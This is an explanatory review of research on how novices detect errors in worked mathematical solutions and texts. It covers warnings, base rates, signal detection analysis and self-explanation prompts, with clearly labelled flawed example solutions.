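# Prompts and strategies that help novices detect errors in worked solutions

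## What counts as detecting an error, and how often do novices do it unprompted?

A worked solution is a problem together with its answer and the written steps leading to that answer. Textbooks, students and AI systems all produce worked solutions, and some contain errors. Detecting an error means reading the solution and recognising that something in it is wrong. This is a different task from solving the problem, though the two draw on much of the same knowledge. A novice is a reader without the training to reliably solve or judge problems of a given kind, so a first-year mathematics student is not a novice at percentages but may well be one at proofs.

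Several lines of research bear on how novices detect errors. In the 1970s, reading researchers began planting contradictions in short passages to see whether children and adults noticed them. Mathematics educators study proof validation, which means reading an argument to decide whether it proves its claim. Instructional psychologists give students solutions with deliberate mistakes, usually to find out whether the students learn more that way. Better learning in these studies is not evidence of better error detection, because a student can learn plenty from a flawed solution after someone else has pointed out the flaw.

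### Four levels of detection

A reader can judge that a solution is wrong, locate the error, explain why it is an error, and correct it. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave high-school students in Shanghai a problem that shows how different these steps can be. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of 1/x + 2/y, where x and y are positive numbers that add up to 1. The flawed solution twice uses the standard inequality that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. This gives √(xy) ≤ 1/2 for x and y, and 1/x + 2/y ≥ 2√2/√(xy) for 1/x and 2/y. Combining the two results gives a supposed minimum of 4√2, about 5.66.

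Both inequalities are true, and the arithmetic is correct. But the first becomes an equality only when x = y, and the second only when y = 2x. No pair of positive numbers meets both conditions, so the expression never reaches 5.66. Its minimum is 3 + 2√2, about 5.83. A reader who calls the solution wrong has judged it. One who points to the step that combines the two inequalities has located the error, and one who adds that the equality conditions can't both hold has explained it. One who derives 3 + 2√2 has corrected it.

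Luo and colleagues scored the levels separately for sixteen students at a selective school, eight of high mathematical ability and eight of average ability. All of them knew that they were looking for errors. On the minimum problem, five of the eight average students judged the solution wrong and located the error, four explained it and two wrote a correct solution. On a second problem the counts ran 5, 5, 4 and 3. The third was a mock proof that 5 is greater than 16, where no one needs help with the verdict. Its author multiplies two inequalities together although one of them has negative numbers on both sides, a step that the rules do not allow. Only two of the eight average students could find that step. All eight high-ability students located the error every time. (The mean scores in the paper do not square with these counts, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The gap between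 the groups is large either way.)

One of the average students described the lowest level when he or she said, "I know it is wrong, but I cannot find where it is wrong." Another checked the calculations in the minimum problem line by line. He remarked that something felt strange, checked the calculations again, found no mistakes in them and accepted the solution after nearly six minutes. His suspicion was correct, but he did not act on it because he had no way to link it to a specific step.

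Students can correctly reject a flawed proof without having a sound reason. In an experiment that Lara Alcock and Keith Weber published in 2005, thirteen undergraduate mathematics majors assessed a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, reports that only two of the six did so for a legitimate mathematical reason. The detection rate is therefore 46% if a correct verdict is enough, or 15% if students must also have a legitimate reason.

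The four unsound rejections should not count as successes, because a reader who rejects a bad proof for an irrelevant reason will also reject good proofs for that reason. Weber describes an example from earlier work by Gary Martin and Guershon Harel, in which trainee elementary-school teachers judged proofs by their layout. They would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format and reject valid proofs written as paragraphs.

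### How often novices reach even the first level

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University to judge whether six short arguments were valid, with no time limit. Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 of their verdicts. The undergraduates, who had done well in mathematics at school and had taken two semesters of proof-based courses, rejected them in 26 of 54 verdicts (48%), about the rate expected from guessing.

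The mathematicians disagreed about the other three arguments, splitting six to six on one of them. Some of their objections concerned style, and others concerned how much a proof may leave unsaid. The undergraduates rejected these debatable arguments 28 times out of 54, slightly more often than the ones with plain mistakes. Because a debatable proof may not be sound, this figure doesn't show how often students wrongly reject sound proofs. Still, it gives no sign that they were more likely to reject an argument when it contained a plain mistake. Annie Selden and John Selden had earlier found that undergraduates' initial judgments of four of the same arguments were no better than chance.

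"Unprompted" can mean without help or without being told to judge the solution, and the difference probably matters a lot. The Loughborough students had no help, but they knew that their job was to judge. Someone reading a solution for the answer has no such instruction. Rates from proof-validation experiments are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often novices detect errors in everyday reading, at least for material of similar difficulty.

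### What a reader has to do in order to notice

In *Realizing That You Don't Understand* (1979), the psychologist Ellen Markman gave elementary-school children essays that contradicted themselves. The children noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones, but even twelve-year-olds judged a sizable proportion of essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies to be comprehensible. Poor memory, an inability to draw the inferences, and reluctance to speak up did not explain these results. Markman found that the children could recall the relevant statements, could work out what followed from them, and were mostly willing to challenge the experimenter.

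Markman concluded that noticing an inconsistency takes a sequence of operations. The reader has to encode the statements and store them, then draw whatever inferences bring the conflict into the open. Next the reader must retrieve both propositions and hold them in working memory together, and finally compare them. Children in the third to sixth grades could carry out these operations and did not do so spontaneously. (In follow-up experiments Markman had children repeat the sentences, or warned them that a problem existed.)

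The minimum problem shows where the sequence can stop. The student who spent six minutes on it had certainly encoded the lines, but the solution did not state the two equality conditions in a form that visibly conflicted. To find the conflict, he would have had to work out that equality in the first inequality requires x = y, remember that while working out that the second requires y = 2x, and then compare the two. Instead, he checked each line against the rules of arithmetic, and each line passed.

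In mathematics, a warrant is the general principle that entitles an author to move from one line to the next. Authors often leave it out because they think it obvious. According to Inglis and Alcock, a reader must decide at each line whether the step needs a warrant, infer the one the author had in mind, and evaluate whether it holds. Most students do not infer and check warrants when they validate proofs, according to Weber's summary of the 2005 experiment, and tend instead to check what is written on the page.

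A prompt can help at any of these points, and prompts that look alike may act at different ones. Asking readers to reread mainly helps encoding. A self-explanation prompt, which asks readers to state why a step follows, targets the missing inference. Writing down intermediate results reduces the load on working memory, and substituting the answer back into the original problem gives readers a comparison they would not otherwise have made. A prompt can therefore fail because it strengthens an operation the reader was already performing well, as when a second look at the arithmetic did not help the student with the strange feeling.

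A prompt cannot help readers recall knowledge they don't have. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, tested beginners on two kinds of programming error. Syntactic errors break the rules for the form of code, such as a missing bracket. Semantic errors affect what the code does, such as a loop that stops one step too early. The researchers divided 128 students into four groups, whose examples contained syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. They measured how accurately the students detected and corrected the errors and, separately, how much they learned.

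The beginners corrected syntactic errors with comparatively high accuracy and rarely detected semantic ones. Correcting syntactic errors improved learning, but semantic errors had no effect on it. Beege and colleagues conclude that the semantic errors were too difficult for novices to find and fix. Markman's analysis suggests why. A reader can immediately check a missing bracket against a rule, but to detect a semantic error, they must work out what the program will do, remember what it was supposed to do, and compare the two. A solution with no syntactic errors can still contain many semantic ones.

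### Failing to report is not failing to notice

All these figures rest on what readers said or marked. Winograd and Johnston (1980) objected to that practice in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, after running such an experiment themselves. They gave twenty sixth-graders four short stories about a circus or a church, each with one sentence that did not belong. For example, "My mother's best dish fell off the dinner table and broke" appeared in the middle of a circus visit. To make criticism easier, they told the children that other sixth-graders had written the stories. After each story they asked up to ten questions, starting with "Any comments?" and becoming more direct.

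All four errors were mentioned by 56% of the good readers and 18% of the poor readers. Showing the children a picture of the setting beforehand and having them imagine what they might see there made no significant difference. Winograd and Johnston did not trust these low figures, because some children had explained away one of the errors by assuming that the teacher in the story was at Sunday school. Without that story, the figures rose to 88% for good readers and 45% for poor readers.

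In 41% of cases, the children mentioned the out-of-place sentence during the reading, and in another 31% they mentioned it in response to one of the first four questions. In five of the remaining 22 cases, they mentioned it only when asked directly whether any sentences did not fit. The experiment does not show whether those children had already noticed the problem and kept quiet, or looked for it only because of the question.

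Winograd and Johnston list a dozen reasons why a reader who monitors their understanding well might still not report an error. The reader may hesitate to criticise an adult in a test, may assume the writer made a slip and ignore it, or may expect a later sentence to clear it up. Readers also set their own standards for understanding, so someone reading for the main idea may be satisfied with a text in which one detail conflicts with the rest. Winograd and Johnston recommended that experimenters set the standard themselves, use several kinds of task, and rely less on verbal reports and more on what readers do.

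Later researchers took up the last of these suggestions and measured what readers do. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, Baker and Anderson (1981) had 90 college students read history passages one sentence at a time on a computer, which recorded how long each sentence stayed on the screen and when the students went back. The students spent more time on sentences that conflicted with the rest of the passage and returned to them more often. In an earlier experiment, Baker had found that students correctly identified only 38% of planted confusions, even after learning that the passages contained some. Many had apparently dealt with the confusions while reading, either by inventing an interpretation that removed them or by deciding they were too trivial to matter.

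In an eye-tracking study, Eilers, Tiffin-Richards and Schroeder (2018) gave fourth-graders sentences in which a pronoun did not match the gender of its subject. The children looked longer at the mismatched pronouns, but not all of them reported a mismatch, and in a second experiment with 75 children only half detected it. Inglis and Alcock also recorded eye movements, partly because thinking aloud can change how people read. They left participants alone in the room and asked only for a verdict on each proof, which removes much of the social awkwardness that worried Winograd and Johnston. The undergraduates still did no better than chance. They spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, as one would expect of people looking for warrants.

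Some readers who report no error have still noticed something. But if they look longer at an error and then accept the solution, that still counts as a miss when they are about to rely on it. The difference between noticing and reporting matters more when evaluating prompts, because a prompt that increases the number of reported errors may have helped people see them or may only have made people more willing to object.

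### Telling discernment from suspicion

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates those two effects. It starts from the hit rate, which is the share of flawed solutions that a reader marks as flawed, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound solutions that the reader marks as flawed. A reader who marks every solution as flawed has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

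From the two rates one calculates sensitivity, which measures how well the reader tells flawed solutions from sound ones, whatever the readiness to object:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The formula is based on the idea that every solution leaves the reader with some degree of doubt. Flawed solutions leave more on average, but the bell curves of doubt for flawed and correct solutions overlap, and d′ is the distance between their centres. When d′ is 0, the reader cannot tell flawed solutions from correct ones. The criterion is the amount of doubt the reader needs before calling a solution flawed. One common measure of it is minus half the sum of the two z values, and a higher value means the reader is more reluctant to call a solution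 flawed.

Suppose a reader checks 100 solutions, 10 of which are flawed, for a base rate of 10%. In this invented example, the unaided reader flags 40% of the flawed solutions (the hit rate) and 5% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). After a warning that some solutions contain errors, the hit rate rises to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. For comparison, the table also shows a reader whom the warning only makes more suspicious, and one who becomes better at telling flawed solutions from correct ones.

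| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught (of 10) | Sound solutions flagged (of 90) | Share of objections that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40% | 5% | 4 | 4.5 | 47% | 1.39 |
| After the warning | 60% | 20% | 6 | 18 | 25% | 1.09 |
| More suspicion only | 60% | 13% | 6 | 11.5 | 34% | 1.39 |
| Better discernment | 60% | 5% | 6 | 4.5 | 57% | 1.90 |

If we counted only the errors caught, the last three readers would look equally successful, with six each instead of four. But the warned reader has become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, because sensitivity has fallen from 1.39 to 1.09 along with the criterion, which has fallen from about 0.95 to 0.29. This reader catches two more errors but raises 13.5 more false alarms, and three out of four objections are now mistaken. Plain accuracy is also a poor guide. The unaided reader gets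 89.5 of the 100 verdicts right and the warned reader 78, while someone who accepts every solution without reading it gets 90.

False alarms do less harm when errors are more common. If 50 of the 100 solutions were flawed, the same reader with the same warning would catch 30 errors and flag only 10 sound solutions, so three out of four objections would be right. A prompt can therefore be well worth using when the source errs half the time, even if it is a nuisance when the source seldom errs.

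Many experiments on error detection provide only half of the data the formula needs. All three solutions that Luo and colleagues used, all four of Winograd and Johnston's stories, and the proof in Alcock and Weber's experiment contained errors, so a reader who objected to everything would have judged them all correctly. Asking readers to locate and explain the error partly guards against this, because objecting to everything doesn't help a reader find the line that is wrong.

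## Does it help to be told that an error exists?

Warnings about errors differ in how much they reveal. A teacher handing out a worked solution might say that it may contain an error, that it does contain one, that errors are common in solutions from this source, or that the error is in line four. Saying that there may be an error only tells students to be careful. If they are told that there is one, they know the solution is wrong but still have to find the error. Hearing that errors are common affects how much doubt they should need before objecting, and if they are told the line, they don't have to search for it.

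Researchers have tested all four messages, but mostly with factual errors and contradictions in prose, and seldom with errors in worked solutions. The prose experiments are still informative because their readers usually had the knowledge they needed to spot the errors. If a warned student can miss the false claim that Ronald Reagan was governor of Montana, a warning alone probably won't be enough for a novice to notice a misused inequality.

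### There may be an error

The Montana claim comes from an experiment that Linda Baker published in 1985. *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (Baker and Wagner, 1987) reports the result. When Baker asked college students only to underline anything they found hard to understand, 24% noticed that the state was wrong. When she told students that some passages contained facts that conflicted with what they already knew, 51% noticed. When questioned afterwards, most of the students knew that Reagan had governed California.

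The rate doubled, but the two groups had different tasks as well as different warnings. A student could notice Montana and still not underline it, because a wrong state is not hard to understand. The task also mattered for proofreading in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, where participants detected about 10 percentage points fewer misspellings when the instructions stressed understanding the text than when they stressed finding errors. Asking people to do both worked as well as asking them only to look for errors.

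Baker and Anderson found no benefit from a warning. They told half of their 90 students, before they read the history passages, that some paragraphs contained conflicting statements and that they should make a mental note of any they found. The alerted students did not read more slowly, look back more often or notice more of the inconsistencies while reading. Baker and Anderson suggest that all the students were already reading carefully because they expected questions afterwards. A general warning may therefore be most helpful to people who would otherwise read casually or for some other purpose, which would also fit the Reagan and proofreading results.

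A milder nudge had no significant effect either. Brown and Gummerum (2025), in *Trust issues*, had some of their 375 adolescents judge the truth of news headlines first, to get them thinking about accuracy. All of them then read pairs of web pages on scientific topics, one page in each pair containing four planted errors, and answered questions on which the two pages disagreed. The headline exercise did not make them significantly more likely to take their answers from the accurate page. (This is a measure of trust in a source, not of detection.)

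Readers miss many errors even when they are searching for them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) warned 94 psychology students that the texts might contradict themselves and asked them to find any contradictions. An experimenter first went through a practice text aloud and explained its contradictions. Each student then read three texts, two of which contained a contradiction, and could reread them freely. The two conflicting sentences were always next to each other at the end of the text. In one text, for example, a sentence about frequent swings in public opinion came just before a sentence that tried to explain "this stability".

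Half the students read single paragraphs, and half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The researchers also varied the wording of the contradiction. In the "given" version, the last sentence used a phrase such as "this stability" to refer back to something supposedly established. In the "new" version, it presented the stability as a new conclusion. After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4.

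| Length of text | Wording of the contradiction | Missed (of 47) | Missed, with understanding rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 5 | 3 |
| One paragraph | New | 15 | 7 |
| Three paragraphs | Given | 17 | 11 |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 | 24 |

Glenberg and colleagues explain the effect of wording by suggesting that readers check a phrase that points back against what they have already read, which exposes a mismatch, but simply attach a new conclusion to the rest. Readers give high ratings because they assume they are understanding a text until something goes wrong, and a contradiction they never notice can't alert them. Ratings of 3 or 4 accompanied 45 of the 66 misses and 97 of the 122 detections, so a feeling of having understood was a poor clue to whether the reader had missed something.

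Adding two harmless paragraphs at the start made students worse at telling a contradictory ending from a sound one, rather than just more reluctant to object. The hit rate for the two wordings together fell from 79% for single paragraphs to 51% for the longer texts. Greater reluctance alone would also have lowered false alarms, but on the last two sentences of the sound texts these went from 15% to 19%. By a rough calculation, d′ halved from 1.8 to 0.9. Errors may be similarly harder to detect at the end of a long worked solution.

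Readers can miss many inconsistencies even when asked to judge every sentence. In three experiments reported in *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026), adults judged whether each sentence of short stories was consistent with everything before it, and they overlooked 40% or more of the inconsistencies. Unrelated parts of the story separated the two conflicting statements, so readers had to recall the earlier one. The study followed up work by Singer and colleagues, whose readers missed nearly half of the inconsistent sentences in the same task, even though similar inconsistencies slowed people's reading.

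### There is one

Markman warned children that a problem existed, to encourage them to evaluate more carefully. This was sensible because the children in her studies could make the necessary comparisons but did not do so on their own, and knowing that something is wrong gives a child a reason to start. However, the child still has to work out which two statements conflict.

Adults who know for certain that there is an error can also fail at that point. The students in Baker's earlier experiment detected 38% of the confusions, even though they knew there were confusions to find and could reread the passages.

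Luo and colleagues' mock proof that 5 is greater than 16 is a similar case with actual solution steps. The absurd conclusion shows that one of the steps is wrong, yet most of the average students could not find that step. Knowing that a rule has been broken is little help to someone who does not know, or does not think of, the restriction on multiplying inequalities with negative numbers.

When readers are told that a solution contains an error, an experimenter can only score whether they locate or explain it. A reader who picks one of five lines at random will be right a fifth of the time, so a correct explanation is better evidence than a correct line number.

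### Discernment or more suspicion?

If a warning raises the share of errors that readers catch, they may have become better at telling errors from sound statements, or they may only have become more willing to report an error. The Reagan figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover one false statement and no true ones. A follow-up study by Baker and Anderson suggests how suspicious people can become when they search for errors. They gave 36 students at another university single paragraphs from the history passages, told them that some contained an inconsistent fact, and asked them to circle the sentence and explain the problem. The students circled the right sentence in 74% of paragraphs with an inconsistent main idea and 61% of those with an inconsistent detail, but they accepted only 27% of the sound paragraphs.

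Many of the mistaken objections drew on outside knowledge. Some students protested that early Moslem society did not have serfs and poor peasants, although nothing in the paragraph contradicted the claim that it did. Students in the main experiment, who only had to pick a line number, had accepted 68% of the sound paragraphs. Baker and Anderson think having to write an explanation may have made the second group read more strictly, but they also note that these students came from a different population.

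The most careful attempt to separate discernment from suspicion used trick questions. Most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take in the Ark?", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and a warning does not remove it. When Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the effect in 1981, they told participants that some questions might be distorted, but *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong.

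Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, gave students both distorted and sound questions to measure false alarms as well as hits. In their second experiment, one group had to answer the sound questions and say "can't say" to the distorted ones. The other group only pressed a button to label each question as distorted or normal, without answering it. All the participants knew that some questions would be distorted, so the experiment compared looking for distortions while answering questions with only looking for distortions.

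Counting only questions whose underlying fact the student knew, the hit rate was 40% in the answering group and 62% in the group that only searched. The false-alarm rate was also higher in the searching group, at 11% compared with 5%, so d′ calculated from these group rates was only slightly higher, at 1.53 compared with 1.39. Kamas and colleagues used a related measure of sensitivity, A′, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The groups' scores of 0.79 and 0.83 did not differ significantly. Their measure of the criterion did differ significantly, with the searchers more willing to object but still reluctant overall.

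The searching group's additional hits probably came from people who would otherwise have answered "don't know". The answering group gave that response to 19% of the distorted questions, but the searching group did not have the option. The two groups treated almost the same share of distorted questions as normal, 37% in the answering group and 38% in the searching group.

The experiment had about 26 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a small gain in sensitivity. Still, it shows that students can catch 22 percentage points more of the errors with hardly any gain in discernment.

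### Errors are common here

Readers who expect many errors should object more readily. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how common distorted questions were and found that participants caught a larger share of the errors when there were more of them, though they still missed many.

Signal detection theory predicts this pattern even if sensitivity stays the same. For a reader who minds misses and false alarms equally, the criterion c that gives the most correct verdicts is

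c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the base rate and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a reader with a d′ of 1.39. If half of all solutions are flawed, the best criterion is 0, which gives a hit rate of about 76% and a false-alarm rate of 24%. If one in ten is flawed, the best criterion is about 1.58, and the same reader should catch only 19% of the flawed solutions and flag 1% of the sound ones. Nothing about this reader's mathematics has changed between the two cases.

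So if detections rise when errors become common, or fall when they become rare, readers' skill or care has not necessarily changed. The fall can still be a serious problem. Someone who relies on an answer for a medicine dose should mind a missed error far more than a false alarm, and so should set a lower criterion for reporting an error than the formula gives.

Readers can also seem better at detecting errors than they are when an experiment includes too many. In Baker and Wagner's first experiment, 32 students listened to 64 separate sentences, of which 42 were false, and judged whether each was true or false. They caught 89% of the false facts in main clauses and 81% of those in subordinate clauses, where a claim sounds like background. These rates are high, but the sentences were short, the facts were familiar, and about two in three sentences were false, a higher proportion than in most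 sources people choose to consult.

### The error is in this step

Pointing out where an error may be should help the most, and in ordinary proofreading it does. Participants in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* had much more trouble finding errors than fixing them. They missed 39% of the errors in unmarked passages, including mistakes of spelling, grammar and meaning, but failed to correct only 7% when the errors were already marked.

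The help was smaller with the Moses questions. Kamas and colleagues printed the critical word in capitals, such as "MOSES" or "NOAH", and told participants that the capitals might help them decide but did not prove that a question was distorted. In a first run with 40 students, the hit rate rose from 48% to 62%, but false alarms rose from 4% to 9%. A second run, which counted only facts that participants had shown they knew, gave similar results, and mentioning the capitals in the instructions made no difference. In both runs, sensitivity improved a little and the criterion fell. Across the two runs, participants still answered a quarter of the distorted questions as if they were normal, even though the wrong word was in capitals.

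A subtler hint improved detection without making participants more suspicious. Just before the ark question, some participants answered a question about something that sets Moses apart from Noah, such as which sea Moses parted. Their hit rate was 59%, compared with 47% after an unrelated question, and false alarms did not rise. Sensitivity increased, and the criterion showed no significant change. The hint brought to mind the knowledge that makes the mismatch visible, without telling anyone where to look. In the minimum problem described earlier, a comparable hint would be to ask when each of the two inequalities becomes an equality, just before the step that combines them. This may not work as well in mathematics, because a student may not know the answer to the hint question.

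In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl had students explain correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. They highlighted the errors for some students but not for others. Students with little prior knowledge did significantly better when the errors were highlighted. Students with more prior knowledge gained nothing from the highlighting, but studying incorrect solutions helped them later apply what they had learned to quite different problems.

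Große and Renkl measured what the students learned and found that highlighting errors helped beginners. This result is useful to a teacher who wants beginners to learn from mistakes, but less useful to a beginner reading alone, who has no one to mark the errors. A reader who needs an error marked hasn't found it, and the benefit of highlighting suggests that many beginners had trouble finding the errors themselves. Beege and colleagues' beginners had the same difficulty and rarely detected errors in what a program did.

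### Warned readers can still absorb the error

People sometimes adopt a false statement even after a warning. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, gave students stories that contained false facts and later tested their general knowledge. Warning the students about errors did not reduce how often they answered with the false facts. Making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention for checking, did not help either. Having students press a key each time they detected an error reduced the later mistakes but did not eliminate them. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary, students still repeated about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading.

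All these figures concern what readers did with the errors later, so they don't show how many errors a warning helps people detect. They do show that missing an error can lead to mistakes later. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, students sometimes named the wrong person on a later test, for instance by answering that Moses took the animals on the ark. They did this 13.8% of the time if they had seen the distorted question and 2.7% of the time if they had seen the correct one.

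Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, list other measures that had failed to stop readers from using false statements:

- warnings, whether before or after reading
- recalling the correct fact beforehand
- reading the story several times
- presenting it more slowly
- pointing out the statements that might be false

Some of these even made matters worse. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed the phrases that readers ought to evaluate in red. Readers then used the false phrases more often in later answers, including those that contradicted well-known facts. The red type drew attention to the phrases, but readers evidently did not check them.

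Making readers do something about each error did help. In experiments by Rapp and colleagues, students read a 19-page story in which characters made true and false claims about the world, then judged statements on the same topics. Students who had to correct the inaccuracies as they read made substantially fewer mistakes. Correcting a statement forces readers to recall the right fact while looking at the wrong claim. They can do this only if they know the right fact, and Rapp and colleagues had chosen claims that most students could already judge correctly. Novices checking a solution often can't supply the correct step, so the same instruction may help them less.

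### What a real reader can know

Outside an experiment, readers seldom know whether a solution contains an error. Anyone who can truthfully tell them that it does, or where the error is, has usually already found it or has the right answer to compare with. But if two solutions to the same problem end in different answers, for example, at least one must be wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which.

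That leaves general warnings and base rates. Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. The prose experiments suggest that this will mostly help people who would otherwise read only for the answer, but there is little reason to expect it to improve their discernment.

A base rate of errors is more useful if it is specific to the kind of problem being checked. Suppose a source gets one in fifty routine calculations wrong, but one in three proofs. A user who knows this can reasonably accept a calculation after a quick look, and can decline to rely on a proof they can't follow even if they haven't found an error in it.

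## Does explaining each step to oneself reveal the wrong one?

Readers who have been warned about errors may doubt a solution without knowing how to check it. A self-explanation prompt has them state, for each line, which rule allows the step and which earlier line it uses. If no rule allows the step, they should be unable to name one, which is a clue that the step is wrong.

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, trace the term "self-explanation" to a 1989 experiment in which Chi and colleagues had undergraduates read chapters on Newtonian mechanics and then solve 19 problems. The good students, who solved 82% of the problems on average, had produced more explanations of their own while reading than the poor students, who solved 46%. Good students may explain more only because they understand more, so later researchers trained or prompted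 people to explain and compared them with people who received neither training nor prompts.

### One false step, two prompts

The following solution contains one error:

1. 3(x + 5) = 27
2. 3x + 5 = 27
3. 3x = 22
4. x = 22/3

The right answer is 4, and the error is in line 2. Given a vague prompt such as "Explain this line to yourself", a reader might say, "They multiplied out the brackets." That describes what the author meant to do, but it gives no rule to check the line against. A more specific prompt would be "Which rule turns the line above into this one, and what does it do to each term?" The rule is a(b + c) = ab + ac. It turns x into 3x and 5 into 15, but line 2 has 5 instead of 15.

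Researchers on self-explanation draw a similar distinction. LearnLab's *Prompted Self-explanation*, a reference page on teaching methods, defines a self-explanation inference as knowledge that goes beyond what the sentence explicitly said. A 20-minute booklet from Loughborough University teaches students to tell self-explanations from paraphrases, which only restate the line, and from monitoring comments such as "I understand this". The remark about multiplying out the brackets is close to a paraphrase.

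Even the pointed prompt works only if the reader knows the rule and applies it. Someone who says "distributive law" and moves on will overlook the 15. Someone who believes that a number in front of brackets multiplies only the first term will state that false rule without getting stuck and consider line 2 explained. Lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from line 2, so this reader will explain them well and still end up with a wrong answer.

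The minimum problem described earlier is harder still, because the two inequalities do prove that 1/x + 2/y is never less than 4√2. A reader who asks which rule allows that conclusion will find a valid one. To find the error, the reader has to ask whether the expression ever equals 4√2, as it must if 4√2 is its smallest value.

### What mathematicians do between the lines

Experts appear to look for these missing rules without a prompt. When Inglis and Alcock recorded eye movements, mathematicians' eyes moved between lines 78.8 times per proof on average, compared with 53.3 times for undergraduates, although the two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time.

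One of the flawed proofs claimed to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5 and 13 do. Its author assumes there are finitely many, multiplies them together and adds 4. The result also leaves remainder 1. The author then asserts that every number leaving remainder 1 is divisible by a prime that leaves remainder 1. This is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. Eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted the proof.

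For this proof, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked from a line back to the one before it and then returned. They took this as a sign that the reader was searching for the warrant that connects the two lines. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that did not, while undergraduates made 5.0 more. Six of the eight steps needed a warrant, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect that mathematicians look back more in general. Eye movements also can't show whether a reader found the warrant, or was even looking for one.

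Both groups looked back significantly more where a warrant was needed, so the undergraduates may have sensed that something was missing but put less effort into finding it. If so, a prompt to keep looking could help them. If instead they did not recognise which steps needed a warrant, or could not judge the warrants they found, they would need to learn more mathematics.

### Trained students understand proofs better

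Inglis and Alcock suggested teaching students to infer and evaluate warrants, and thought a short training package might substantially improve students' ability to judge proofs. Their experiments with Hodds tested such a package, but measured students' understanding of proofs rather than their ability to judge them.

In the first experiment, 76 mathematics undergraduates were split into two groups. One spent about 20 minutes on slides that taught self-explanation, and the other spent slightly less time reading about the history of right-angled triangles. Both groups then read a proof and commented on it line by line. The trained students gave an average of 6.0 explanations based on a definition or theorem that the proof left unstated, compared with 3.2 in the other group. They also averaged 18.2 out of 28 on a comprehension test, compared with 14.2 for the others. That difference is 0.95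 standard deviations, which is large for such a short lesson.

A second experiment tracked the eyes of 28 students as they read silently. After training, students moved between lines more often and looked longer at each point, which suggests greater effort. They scored 7.56 out of 10 for comprehension, compared with 5.56 for students without the training, although the groups did not differ significantly in reading time. In the third experiment, 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes of a lecture studying either the training or advice on time management. The trained group's advantage was smaller, at 0.41 standard deviations, and was still 0.35 after 20 days.

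Hodds and colleagues see these results as consistent with the idea that students can reason correctly but miss logical errors because they do not read thoroughly. That may be right, but better comprehension of a proof is only indirect evidence for it. The first experiment used a valid proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A direct test could use the related but flawed proof about remainder 1.

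If numbers each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, their product also leaves remainder 1. A number that leaves remainder 3 must therefore have at least one prime factor that leaves remainder 3, and the sound proof relies on this. The corresponding claim about remainder 1 is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. A student who can explain the sound proof knows nearly everything needed to reject the flawed one, but Hodds and colleagues did not give the trained students a flawed version to judge.

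The wording of the training also makes it hard to extend the result to detecting errors. After each line, students had to ask themselves whether they understood the ideas in it, why the author had used them, and how they linked to other ideas. These questions suit a proof known to be correct. Readers answer them by looking for the author's reason, and someone who can't find it may blame their own understanding. Only one instruction comes close to telling students to look for errors. It tells them to raise questions when new information seems to contradict what they currently understand.

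### Which prompts help people learn

The broader evidence also concerns learning. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) presents a meta-analysis, which Bisra and colleagues first published in 2018, of experiments that compared learners who were told to explain things to themselves with learners who were not. Across 69 effects and 5,917 participants, the explainers did better by an average of 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). In the eight experiments where people studied worked solutions, the average was 0.36. The researchers sorted the outcomes into categories such as recall, problem solving and transfer (applying what one has learned to new problems), but no category was for detecting errors.

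Some of the benefit of self-explanation may come from spending more time on the material. The average advantage was 0.72 in the 16 experiments where explaining took measurably longer and 0.41 in the five where both groups took equally long. This difference was not statistically significant, and most experiments did not report times for each group. When the comparison group received a ready-made explanation, self-explanation still had an advantage of 0.35, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from producing the explanation oneself.

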